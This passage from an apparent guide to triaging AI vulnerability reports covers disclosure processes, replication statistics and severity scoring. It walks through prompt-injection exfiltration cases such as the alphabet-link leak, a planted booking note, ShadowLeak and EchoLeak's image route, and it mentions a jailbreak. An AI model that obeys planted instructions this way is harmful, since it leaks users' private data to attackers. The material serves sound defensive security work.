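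The first answer was wrong because the leak let an outsider read private conversations. That answer was probably based on only one cause of the leak, which was that Claude had obeyed a document it was only supposed to summarise. This is a model failure, and Anthropic's security bounty excluded many of those.

A later leak is a good test of who should be responsible for such a case. Willison (2026), a developer's weblog, describes an attack that used a website with a special page for Claude. The page offered user profiles under links, one for each letter of the alphabet. By following the links one after another, Claude could spell out what it knew about its user, and the attacker could read the letters from the site's record of visits. The attack extracted the user's name, home city and employer.

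The privacy team could claim this case because personal data had reached a stranger. It could look for other victims and work out whom to notify, but it could not stop the next leak. The model engineers could claim it because Claude had trusted a hostile page. They could train Claude to be more suspicious, which would also help against other attacks, but training takes time and some attempts would probably still succeed. The product engineers had built a web tool that let Claude open links it found on a fetched page. They could remove that ability, which is how Anthropic fixed the vulnerability. Claude may have been as easy to deceive as before, but the attacker could no longer get the letters out. The change also stopped Claude from following such links for legitimate purposes.

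The product team should be responsible for the repair because it can close the leak soonest. The security response team should manage the case, because an attacker is involved and someone has to keep following up with the other teams. Privacy staff would search the logs for similar visits, and if they found any, the report would become an incident. The model engineers would keep the page as a test for later versions.

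This division would also have suited Rehberger's report, because his suggested fix, letting Claude communicate from the sandbox only with the logged-in user's account, is a change to the product. It would not suit a report that a user can talk a model into explaining a chemical weapon. No link or tool is at fault there, so the safety team should own the case and the engineers responsible for the model and its filters should own the repair.

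Anthropic paid no bounty for the alphabet attack because, it said, it had already identified the problem internally. The attack still worked when the outside finders tried it. Anthropic may have found the flaw only days earlier, but a flaw that staff find needs an owner and a deadline as much as one reported from outside.

### A working process before a public programme

In September 2025 the NCSC and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, jointly published *From bugs to bypasses*, which considers how far ordinary vulnerability disclosure could help with "safeguard bypasses", which include jailbreaks. It broadly welcomes public programmes for reporting bypasses, with or without payment. But according to Rowe's summary in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, a developer first needs mature security management and disclosure of its own,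 because without these it might mishandle the bypasses people report.

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* lists the main principles:

- The scope should be clear enough for participants to know what counts as success.
- The developer should review its safeguards internally and deal with the weaknesses it finds before the programme opens.
- Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for instance with unique IDs and tools for copying and sharing a conversation.

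The order matters because a public programme creates work, and the two agencies warned that triage could carry significant overheads. If a company opens a programme while it still has a backlog of known weaknesses, outsiders will spend time rediscovering them and staff will have to close the duplicate reports. The agencies also cautioned that a programme does not automatically make a model safer.

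Their advice draws on the NCSC's research and on AISI's experience of evaluating safeguards and helping to judge a public contest in attacking AI agents. It isn't based on a comparison of companies that followed this order with companies that didn't. Still, two reports to xAI, the developer of the Grok models, suggest what can happen when a company has an address for reports but no dependable process for handling them.

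The earlier report concerned a leaked xAI access key, which works like a password. On 2 March 2025 an automated scan by GitGuardian, a company that looks for exposed credentials, found the key in public code and emailed the employee who had put it there. Nearly two months later the key still worked and gave access to at least 60 private or specially trained models, according to Krebs on Security (2025). GitGuardian's staff then spent hours looking for a security contact before writing to xAI's safety mailbox on 30 April. Twelve hours later xAI asked them to resubmit the report through its bounty programme on HackerOne, although they wanted no reward. A few hours after that, the code was removed and the key stopped working, but nobody told GitGuardian. Its email may have prompted the repair, or xAI may have noticed another researcher's public post about the key.

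In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety programme MATS, sent a universal jailbreak to the same mailbox. xAI's bounty rules told people to report model issues there. He attached screenshots of several harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

This is Barton-Cooper's own account, and it doesn't establish that xAI ignored the jailbreak. The company had fixed the leaked key without telling the people who reported it, and might have done the same here. But a finder who hears nothing can't tell whether the company fixed the problem or never read the email, and may decide to publish. Researchers with personal contacts at a company can sometimes get around this. Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave write that they have needed contacts on the right teams to draw attention to their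 findings. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers before release, so most researchers will have fewer contacts than he does.

### Does fear of liability explain the silence?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies may have a reason to leave such reports unanswered. If a company records that its model can help build a weapon, and someone later uses it to build one, victims could use the record to show that the company knew of the danger and did too little.

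The legal part of this argument is sound but incomplete. In the United States, a developer may have to pay for harm that results from its failure to take reasonable care. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that when a criminal misuses a product, the maker's liability can depend heavily on whether it could have foreseen the misuse. A detailed jailbreak report would make it harder for the developer to claim that it could not. But they also point out that taking precautions lowers a developer's legal risk, so the same law gives a company a reason to read the report and act on it.

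The best evidence that lawyers discourage written records comes from ordinary data breaches. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on interviews with lawyers and security and insurance professionals. Some lawyers said they had tried to prevent risk assessments that showed glaring vulnerabilities, according to the FAIR Institute's *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*. Lawyers seem to have become more cautious after a court ordered Capital One to give its investigators' report to people suing it over the 2019 theft of 100 million customers' data. They responded by limiting written reports from outside investigators still further, according to Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022).

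None of this shows that an AI company has left a jailbreak report unanswered on legal advice. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, though it later withdrew its support. The testimony is evidence that OpenAI worries about liability, but the company still pays selected researchers to send it written reports of biological jailbreaks. A shortage of people to handle xAI's mailbox is at least as likely as legal advice to explain its silence.

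Silence would also give a company little legal protection. A company can decide not to commission an investigator's report, but it can't stop a stranger from writing to it. Barton-Cooper still has his email, and the automated reply is evidence that it arrived.

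## How does a team confirm a flaw when the model's output varies?

After someone at the company reads a report, the next step is to replicate the behaviour. One try was enough to confirm the dental firm's guessable web address, but one try with a language model proves very little. If an engineer enters the reported prompt and the model refuses, the finder may have been mistaken. But the engineer may also have been unlucky, or may have tested a system that differed from the finder's in a way neither could see.

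### Why the same prompt works once and then fails

Some of the variation is deliberate. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one, partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token. Each token affects the ones after it, so a small difference early on can change the rest of the answer. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes how such differences grow in an agent, where a different word can lead to a different search or action.

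Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested how consistently models refuse by sending 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, at four temperatures. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests got a mixture of refusals, partial help and full help. At the highest temperature, a single test of one Llama model matched its usual behaviour only about 90% of the time. Responses to requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, while the model responded consistently to all 15 requests about self-harm. These percentages may not apply to the largest current models.

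Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove all the variation. In Larsen's tests, 5% to 12% of the requests still got mixed results, partly because the model judging the answers was inconsistent. Another cause is that servers process several users' requests together. The size of the batch changes the order in which the machine adds numbers, and the resulting rounding differences can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the company Thinking Machines Lab removed this effect for one small model and got identical output in 1,000 runs, but the server handled about 60% less work. A developer could accept that slowdown on a test machine, but a finder using a public product can't change how the server runs.

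Two people may also be using different systems under the same name. A developer can update a model or its filters without announcing it. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI warns customers that identical requests may give different output over time, and supplies a "system fingerprint", a code that helps them track such changes. The system prompt, the instructions a company places before the user's first message, may differ between a website and a phone app. A product with memory may bring in facts from old conversations. Connected tools return whatever is in the user's inbox or on a web page at that moment.

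Region can matter because a company may apply different rules in different countries. The access route also matters because a coding product such as Cursor gives the model its own instructions and tools. Developers can sometimes use a number called a seed to make the random draws repeatable, but a seed doesn't stop a web page from changing between runs.

### What the report needs to record

An engineer can repeat the test only if the finder wrote down the conditions. A useful report of an AI flaw includes:

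- the exact text of every prompt, in order, with copies of any file or web page that contained the attack
- the complete outputs, including those from failed tries
- the model and version, the date and time, and any conversation ID or system fingerprint
- the access route (website, app, developer interface or another company's product) and the country
- the temperature, seed, reasoning mode and custom instructions, as far as the finder can see or set them
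- whether memory was on, and what it contained
- the connected tools, their permissions and what they returned
- the number of tries, the number of successes, and how the finder decided what was a success.

Longpre and colleagues found that most reporting forms ask only for the model's name, so the finder usually has to volunteer any other details. She can't know some of them, such as the system prompt or the exact build of the model, but the company can look those up if she gives it the conversation's time and ID and it still has the logs.

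### A preliminary replication, step by step

Suppose a researcher reports that a planted booking note made the dental firm's AI assistant email the next day's appointments to an outside address. She used invented patients on her own test copy, and the attack worked in 14 of 20 tries. The firm could check her report like this:

1. Repeat the test as reported. The engineer copies everything, even a misspelling in the note. If the attack keeps failing, the engineer asks the finder what might be missing before closing the report.
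2. Repeat it on a clean account, with no memory, old messages or custom instructions. If the attack now fails, something in the finder's account probably contributed. The flaw may still be real, because ordinary customers' accounts may contain the same thing.
3. Vary one condition at a time. The engineer might switch off memory, then restore it and reword the note. Changing both together would leave it unclear which one mattered. The results can also suggest a repair, for instance if the attack stops when the assistant can email only addresses the clinic already knows.
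4. Count the successes. The team decides beforehand how many tries to make and what counts as a success, then starts a new conversation for each try. If it stopped whenever the numbers looked right, the count would mean little.
5. Test other versions. An older version may show that an update introduced the flaw, and a newer one that an update has already removed it. Comparison with other developers' models, which Anthropic made in the Fable 5 case, has more to do with severity.
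6. Decide whether the flaw is confirmed, unconfirmed or waiting for more information, and record the number of tries behind the decision. An attack that works 5% of the time will fail 20 times in a row on about 36% of occasions, so 20 failures are weak grounds for telling a finder that she was wrong.

Counting is easy in this case because the email either arrives or doesn't. With a jailbreak, somebody has to judge whether the answer is harmful, and careless judging can make the count meaningless. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested an attack that translates harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. When they counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, the attack's success rate was 96%. When they used a model to check whether the answer was specific and convincing, the rate fell to 2.7%. On one of the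 three target models, 31 of the 50 answers they reviewed had only translated the request back into English.

### Does the attack work half the time?

OpenAI announced that an agent hijack must be reproducible at least 50% of the time, but it did not give a minimum number of tries, which affects how reliable the measured rate is. The dental researcher's attack succeeded in 14 of 20 tries, or 70%. An attack that works exactly half the time would succeed 14 or more times in about 6% of 20-try tests.

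A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. The Wilson interval, which Larsen also uses, is a good choice for small samples. If p is the observed success rate, n is the number of tries and z is 1.96 (the value for 95% confidence), the two ends of the interval are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.7 and n = 20, the middle of the interval is 0.668 and the margin is 0.187, so the interval runs from about 48% to 85%. Since part of it lies below 50%, the test has not shown that the attack meets the rule. With the same success rate over 100 tries, the interval narrows to about 60% to 78%, all of it above 50%. One more success in the shorter test would also have been enough, because 15 in 20 gives an interval of about 53% to 89%.

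OpenAI may look only at the observed rate, in which case 14 in 20 passes. That standard would be easier for finders to meet than one requiring the whole confidence interval to be above 50%. Under the stricter standard, an attack that truly worked 60% of the time would pass a 20-try test only about one time in eight. When a result is borderline, it makes sense to run more tries, which a company can usually automate.

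The interval also assumes that the tries are independent and equally likely to succeed. That assumption fails if the developer changes a filter halfway through. The reported success rate will also be too high if the finder tests 30 versions of a note and reports the count for the most successful one. She should settle on the wording first and then count successes in new tries.

### An attacker can try again

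OpenAI's 50% threshold makes triage quicker. An attack that works half the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries, whereas a team would need 59 tries for a 95% chance of seeing one that works 5% of the time succeed. The objection to the threshold is that an attacker may need only one success. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. An attack with a 5% success rate falls far below OpenAI's threshold, but its chance of working at least once in 100 tries is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4%.

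Real attacks fit the formula only roughly. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tried five hijacking tasks on an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. With an independent 57% chance on every attempt, the second figure would have been almost 100%, so some of the attacks must have failed all 25 times. The formula works for one attack with a steady success rate, but it exaggerates the danger when applied to an average over easy and hard cases.

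Repeating a harmful request can get a harmful answer without a jailbreak. Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama 2, an old open model, 50 harmful requests in their original wording. When they tried each request once, their stricter judge counted none of the answers as harmful. When they tried each request 100 times, half of the requests produced at least one answer that it counted as harmful. Some of those may be the judge's mistakes, since a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers will flag at least one in 63% of batches of 100. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that when one success is enough, repeated sampling can improve the success rate of any jailbreak. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of tries.

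An attacker can realistically retry when each attempt takes little time or money and failures go unnoticed. Someone trying to jailbreak a chatbot can keep resending the same request unless the company suspends the account. An attacker who sets up a hostile web page gets another try whenever somebody's agent visits it. Some people will try hundreds of times. In a public competition whose results CAISI helped to analyse, over 400 participants made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents, an average of roughly 600 each.

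Repeated attempts are much less realistic against one careful victim. An attacker who planted the booking note 100 times would fill the receptionist's screen with strange messages, and one failure might be enough to make her call the vendor. Other attacks get only one chance, such as a contract that a lawyer's assistant will summarise once. Someone looking for a dangerous recipe may get one correct answer in 20 but be unable to tell which it is.

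The 50% rule is therefore a defensible condition for payment but a poor measure of danger. A triage team should record the success rate per try and estimate how many tries a real attacker would get. An attack that works 5% of the time has about a 14% chance of working at least once in three tries, which may still be too high if one success would expose every patient's records.

### The flood of AI-written reports

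Replication takes time, and in 2026 companies had less time for each report because AI tools had made reports very easy to write. A language model can produce a polished report of a nonexistent bug, which an engineer may then spend hours ruling out. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data transfer tool curl, estimated that fewer than 5% of the reports the project received in 2025 were legitimate, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026). He closed curl's bug bounty on 1 February 2026 and later reopened reporting without payment.

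The reports then got much better. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026) that junk was no longer a problem and that 15–16% of reports now described confirmed vulnerabilities. Ending the payments may have put off the people sending junk. Better tools probably helped too, since maintainers of more than 20 other projects reported the same trend in his informal poll. But reports were also arriving at twice the 2025 rate, and good reports take longer to handle than obvious nonsense. Willison (2026) quotes Stenberg as writing in May that he was working more than ever and that the flood of reports was continuing.

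Larger programmes saw similar growth. By March, Google had logged more outside reports about Chrome than in all of 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI takes on a bigger role in finding Chrome vulnerabilities* (2026).

False reports can be rated critical if nobody tries to replicate them. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes an analysis by the security firm JFrog of six advisories about the database SQLite. JFrog believes a language model wrote the advisories. The US National Vulnerability Database had flagged the bugs as critical, though one advisory described a patch to a file that had not changed. According to JFrog, this happened because "no step in today's system actually requires a proof-of-concept or bug reproduction."

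Companies have responded by demanding more proof and limiting how many reports they accept. In May, the code-hosting site GitHub said it would judge reports more strictly and wanted a working proof of concept that demonstrated real exploitation. GitHub considers a report incomplete if it says a bug "could lead to" harm without demonstrating that harm. It welcomes the use of AI tools but holds researchers responsible for checking the output. In July, GitHub (2026) announced a permanent invitation-only tier for researchers with a good record. It now pays $10,000 for a critical bug in its public programme and at least $30,000 in the invitation-only tier. Researchers without a sufficient record on HackerOne get up to four initial submissions to establish one.

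Apple asks for a working exploit or a reliable proof of concept, with at least a numbered list of steps. For some rewards, the finder must also capture a Target Flag, a value Apple has placed where a successful attack can reach it. If someone keeps sending unvalidated AI findings, Apple may stop processing that person's reports for 180 days. It has also limited how many reports a researcher can have open at once.

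For some open-source projects, Google began in March to require stronger proof that a reported bug was not hallucinated, such as a patch that the project had already accepted or a reproduction in OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated bug-finding service, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026). On 1 October, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source programme, saying that the vast majority of automated submissions were invalid. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, reports that Google promised an update, though not necessarily a reopening, in the first quarter of 2027. Poireault (2026), in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*, explains that the suspension does not affect reports already filed or reports about the software supply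 chain. Google's bounty for AI products is a separate programme.

### What the new rules cost honest reporters

Asking for a working proof is reasonable, and people who use AI carefully can supply one. On Openwall (2026), a site that hosts security mailing lists, a researcher described an AI-assisted search for bugs. The researcher had sent maintainers 71 reports and confirmed 63 findings by running a proof of concept, a step the researcher called the main quality gate. Maintainers had fixed or otherwise resolved 33 of the problems.

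Limits on the number of reports are harder on honest finders, because they apply before anyone has looked at the evidence. The security startup Bynario used ChatGPT to find more than 50 bugs in Apple's macOS in three weeks. One exploit could give an attacker unrestricted access to a Mac, but Bynario couldn't report it because it had reached Apple's limit, according to MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026). Apple contacted the company after the Financial Times took up the story. Apple said in a statement reproduced by 9to5Mac that researchers can easily ask for a higher limit. A firm with dozens of findings might think to ask, but a newcomer may give up or publish instead.

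Requiring proof also works better for ordinary bugs than for AI flaws. Suppose a real attack on an agent works 30% of the time. A triager who tries it only three times has about a one-in-three chance of seeing it fail every time, and may close the report as unproven. Under rules like GitHub's, a newcomer would then have used one of four chances on a real flaw. The newcomer can reduce this risk by sending a log of every try, but 100 runs of an agent cost money, and the company's filters may suspend the account before the runs are finished.

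AI companies could make confirmation easier by adapting Apple's Target Flags. A company could put a secret value in a test mailbox and invite researchers to make its agent leak it. Anyone who submitted the value would have shown that the attack worked at least once, and the company could count the failures in its logs. This would help little with jailbreaks, because there is no secret to capture and someone still has to read the answers.

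## How does a team judge the data at risk and the likelihood of exploitation?

Once a team has confirmed a flaw, it has to judge how urgent the repair is from what an attacker could take or change and how likely anyone is to try and succeed. A severity rating combines these two judgements, but the team should write down each one first. Otherwise, "medium" could describe an attack that exposes every patient's records but almost never works, or a harmless one that works every time.

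Under Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which covered its AI products until October 2025, reviewers rated impact and probability separately as high, medium or low. Impact meant the potential for privacy violations, financial loss and other harm, and the number of users at risk. Probability depended on what the attacker needed beforehand, such as access to the victim's device, and on how likely the victim was to notice. Google warned finders that these reviews could take more than a week, because reviewers had to work out how a real attack would unfold and what abusers would gain from it.

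The two ratings set the reward. A report rated high on both could earn up to $13,337, while one rated low on both earned only a public credit. A report rated high on one and low on the other earned $1,337, whether the high rating was for impact or probability. Engineers deciding what to repair first need to see both ratings, though equal payment may be fair to the finders.

### What could an attacker take or change?

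The planted booking note made the dental firm's assistant email one day's appointments to an outsider. The finder requested only those appointments, so the team has to find out what other data the same attack could have obtained.

The team can begin with the assistant's permissions. If the assistant can also open the clinic's inbox and the patients' treatment notes, those are at risk, even though nobody has demonstrated a leak of them. The team should then check how much of this data reaches the model during a single request. An assistant with access to 50,000 records may load only a few at a time, which limits the theft unless the planted instructions can make the assistant search for more.

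The team also needs to know whose data is at risk. An attacker who tricks the assistant into revealing the attacker's own appointments gains nothing. But a receptionist's inbox holds letters from patients, staff and suppliers, so many of the people harmed by a leak may never have used the assistant.

The sensitivity of data can depend on what else the attacker gets with it. A list of appointment times is fairly harmless, but the same list with names and reasons for the visit is medical information. Microsoft publishes a data classification for its online services, and its AI scheme uses four of the labels: highly confidential, confidential, general and public. With labels like these, a triage team doesn't have to debate the sensitivity of every document, provided somebody labelled the data correctly.

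The number of people at risk depends partly on how easily the attacker can repeat the attack. Google's *What is an abuse risk?* classifies highly scalable attacks as high risk because they can affect more users. A planted note that works at only one clinic is less serious than one that works at every clinic using the product.

The team should also check whether stolen data can leave the system. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'* (Willison, 2025) gives three conditions for this sort of theft: the system can read private data, it takes in an attacker's text, and it can send data out. The dental assistant's route was email, but a web search, a link or an image that loads from an outside server can also carry data. If the team finds no route, the same injection might only put a private detail into an answer read by the person it belongs to. The team should look for routes that the finder did not use,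 because an attacker may find them later.

Finally, an attacker may be able to change data as well as read it. Deleting an allergy from a patient's records, for example, could lead to an injury that leaking the records would not cause. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced Google's current bounty for AI products, which pays more for attacks that change a victim's account or data. Before bonuses, the top reward for such an attack on a flagship product is $20,000, compared with $15,000 for stealing sensitive data, according to SecurityWeek. Flagship products include Search, the Gemini apps and Gmail, and bonuses can raise a single payment to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

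### How likely is an attack?

To judge likelihood, the team works through what a real attacker would need:

- Access. Anyone can send an email or fill in a booking form. An attack that needs a staff account has far fewer possible attackers, though they may include a disgruntled employee.
- Skill and cost. Devising an attack may take an expert weeks, but if the result is a paragraph of ordinary English, anyone who obtains it can reuse it in a minute.
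- User action. The victim may have to approve a warning, click a link, or do nothing except use the assistant as usual. Each extra step loses the attacker some victims.
- Success rate. The replication tests have already supplied this.
- Public knowledge. A published demonstration, or a similar attack on a competitor's product, makes imitation more likely.
- Signs of use. If the logs show that someone has already used the attack, the team no longer needs to predict whether anyone will. The report has become an incident.

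Finding no sign of an attack in the logs is reassuring only if the attack would have left a trace there. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when connected to a user's Gmail. A crafted email made the tool find sensitive messages and send their contents to an outside website. Researchers reported that it worked every time in their controlled tests. The tool ran on OpenAI's servers and sent the data from there, so a victim's employer could have searched its own computers and network and found nothing. In a case like this, the customer has to ask the AI company to check its own logs.

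### An invented case: one email to 10,000 people

Suppose an attacker sends a malicious email to 10,000 customers of a mail service that offers an AI assistant. The email contains instructions that make the assistant send messages from the inbox to the attacker. The company estimates that 20% of the recipients have connected the assistant, that half of those will use it that week, and that the attack will work on 30% of those users. All of these figures are made up.

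The estimate is 10,000 × 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.30 = 300 exposed mailboxes. The company then blocks 90% of the routes the assistant can use to send data out, and multiplies the estimate by 0.10 to get 30.

Since the estimate is a product, doubling any one factor doubles the result, but some factors are easier to get wrong than others. The table shows how the final figure of 30 changes if one assumption is ten percentage points too optimistic.

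| Assumption | Original estimate | Actual value | Exposed mailboxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients who have connected the assistant | 20% | 30% | 45 |
| Connected users who use it that week | 50% | 60% | 36 |
| Users on whom the injection works | 30% | 40% | 40 |
| Attacks stopped by blocking routes | 90% | 80% | 60 |

The blocking assumption matters most because the calculation uses the 10% that gets through, and a small error in the 90% changes that 10% by a large proportion. A more basic mistake is that blocking 90% of the routes stops 90% of attacks only if attackers choose their routes at random. An attacker can open an account, try the routes one by one and write the email around one that still works. In that case all 300 mailboxes are exposed, and the blocking only delays the attacker by an afternoon.

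The success rate is uncertain too. If the company measured it from six successes in 20 attempts, the 95% Wilson interval is about 15% to 52%, which would put the final figure between about 15 and 52 mailboxes. The estimate also depends on whether 30% is the chance per user or per use. If the assistant rereads the email each time someone uses it, a typical person uses it five times that week, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. The estimate before blocking then rises from 300 to about 830.

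The company can replace most of these guesses with records. Its account database lists who has connected the assistant, and its usage logs show who used it. A log of the messages the assistant opened would narrow the list to people whose assistant read the malicious email. The log of outgoing requests is the most useful record because it can replace both the guess about blocking and the success rate. If it lists 210 customers whose assistants contacted the attacker's address after reading the email, the company can investigate those 210 cases instead of estimating how many there are. It may still miss some if the attacker used several addresses.

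Even an exact count of mailboxes doesn't show how many people are affected, because each mailbox contains other people's messages. Thirty mailboxes at a law firm could expose more people, and more sensitive information, than 300 used mostly for shopping receipts. The company therefore has to finish assessing the data before deciding that 30 is a small number.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that answers employees' questions using their organisation's email, files and chats. In January 2025, Aim Security's research group, Aim Labs, told Microsoft that an outsider could steal some of this material by sending an employee one email. Microsoft finished fixing the service in May and published an advisory on 11 June, according to the timeline in *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025). The vulnerability is listed as CVE-2025-32711.

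Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, the finders' own account, that the attack could leak anything Copilot had loaded to answer a question. That included the conversation so far, the names of the user and organisation, and whatever Copilot had fetched from the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats. Copilot could read only what the employee could read, so an attack on a finance director would have been much worse than one on a new trainee. Reddy and Gujral note that more than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024. Ravia knew of no setting that an administrator could have used to prevent the attack.

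The finders called it a "zero-click" vulnerability because the employee did not have to open the attacker's email or click on anything. The attack still required the employee to ask Copilot a question and Copilot to retrieve the email as relevant. To make this more likely, the finders covered many everyday office topics in the email. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved it for questions on various topics, but gives no success rate.

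The data left through an image in Copilot's answer, which the employee's browser loaded automatically. Microsoft had blocked images from unapproved addresses, but one of its approved services would fetch an outside address on request. Microsoft had closed nearly all the routes, but the finders searched until they found an open one. The invented company's 90% figure has the same weakness. Earlier versions of the attack had needed the employee to click a link or accept an invitation to an unfamiliar website. Every version put the same data at risk, but exploitation became more likely each time the finders removed a step.

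Nobody has reported a real attack that used EchoLeak. Ravia wrote that Microsoft had confirmed that no customers were affected, and Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* included a similar assurance from the company. Microsoft ran the service, so it was better placed to check than anyone else, but it also had the most to lose from saying that customers were affected. Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. This is true in that the finders demonstrated it on a live product, but the phrase is easy to misread as a report that customer data was stolen.

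### What CVSS, EPSS and SSVC measure

CVSS, a formula that many vendors use, scores technical severity from 0 to 10. An analyst records how the attacker reaches the system, how complex the attack is, what privileges and user action it needs, and how much it harms confidentiality, integrity and availability. The base score does not depend on how many people use the product or whether anyone has attacked it.

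The EchoLeak record in GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database, contains two scores under version 3.1 of the formula. Microsoft gave the vulnerability 9.3 (critical), and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high). Both judged that an attacker could exploit it over a network, with low complexity and without privileges or user action, which produced an exploitability subscore of 3.9. They disagreed about impact, which Microsoft scored at 4.7 and the national database at 3.6.

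Microsoft's score of 9.3 and the national database's 7.5 differ because of two judgments. Microsoft judged that the damage spread beyond the vulnerable component, which CVSS 3.1 records as a change of "scope", and that the attacker could alter some data. The national database recorded neither. Without a change of scope, the formula adds the exploitability and impact subscores, so 3.9 + 3.6 = 7.5. With one, it calculates impact differently and multiplies the sum by 1.08, so 1.08 × (3.9 + 4.7) comes to 9.3 after rounding up. The change of scope alone would have raised 7.5 to 8.6, and the data alteration alone would have raised it to 8.2.

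It is hard to say who was right about scope. Copilot is useful because it can access mailboxes and files kept by other programs, so an analyst can treat those as part of Copilot or as separate systems that the attack spread to. The damage to data integrity is also debatable. For the same attack, Ravia claimed a "complete compromise" of Copilot's integrity, Microsoft recorded low damage and the national database recorded none. The theft altered no files, so Ravia's claim seems too strong unless a manipulated answer counts as altered data.

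CVSS version 4.0 addresses part of this problem by replacing scope with separate ratings for the vulnerable system and for other systems affected afterwards. It also distinguishes deliberate user action from passive action, such as ordinary use of a product, and the passive rating suits EchoLeak better than "none". But the formula still doesn't include a success rate, so an injection that works 5% of the time can receive the same score as one that works 95% of the time, unless the analyst tries to reflect the difference in the complexity rating.

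The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is a statistical model that estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. On 16 November 2026 it gave EchoLeak a probability of about 7%, higher than for 94% of the vulnerabilities it covers, according to GCVE. Microsoft had repaired Copilot some 18 months earlier, and customers can't keep running an old copy of it as they can with ordinary software, so the true probability for this exact vulnerability must be close to zero. The publicity and the detailed public account of the attack probably raised the estimate. It may be a better guide to the chance of similar attacks on other assistants, but EPSS was not designed to estimate that.

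EPSS also works only for flaws with a CVE identifier, which many AI flaws don't have. *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2021) explains that these identifiers are for vulnerabilities in products and protocols, not for whole categories of weakness or for configuration errors. The paper also considers what would change, at each stage from discovery to response, if machine learning algorithms or trained models received identifiers. EchoLeak qualified because it was a vulnerability in a named product. A general tendency of models to obey planted text would not qualify, because it is a category of weakness, and neither would a clinic's decision to give its assistant too many permissions, which is a configuration error.

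CERT/CC's Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) produces a decision instead of a number. An analyst follows a tree of questions that ends in a level of urgency, and the tree differs for vendors, deployers and coordinators because they make different decisions. In the GCVE record for EchoLeak, CISA answered three of the questions, giving "none" for exploitation, "yes" for automatable and "total" for technical impact. The answer for exploitation is doubtful because CISA recorded it on 14 June 2025, three days after the finders published their account, and SSVC has a separate answer for vulnerabilities with a public proof of concept.

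The other two answers show that fixed choices can fit an AI flaw poorly. An attacker could automate the sending of emails, but each theft then had to wait for an employee to ask Copilot a suitable question. "Total" is a reasonable description of what happened to the material in one conversation, but an exaggeration for the whole organisation. The tree for deployers is also limited for hosted products, because it helps them decide how quickly to install a repair, and Copilot's customers had nothing to install. Had they known in time, their choice would have been whether to switch off Copilot until Microsoft repaired it.

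Even so, SSVC is probably the easiest of the three to adapt, because adding a branch to a decision tree is easier than changing a standard formula. An AI company could add questions about whether the assistant can send data out and whether it acts without approval.

### Schemes written for AI

*Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (August 2023) introduced Microsoft's own severity scale. If an attacker can use prompt injection to steal another user's data, or perform privileged actions as that user, the flaw is critical when it needs no user interaction and important when it needs one or more clicks. If the attacker can only influence what the model writes, Microsoft calls it a content-related issue and assesses it separately under its principles for responsible AI.

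EchoLeak is critical under this rule, whichever CVSS score is right. The finders' earlier versions of the attack, which needed a click or an accepted invitation, would have been rated only important. A triage engineer can apply the rule in a minute without deciding whether a mailbox is part of Copilot.

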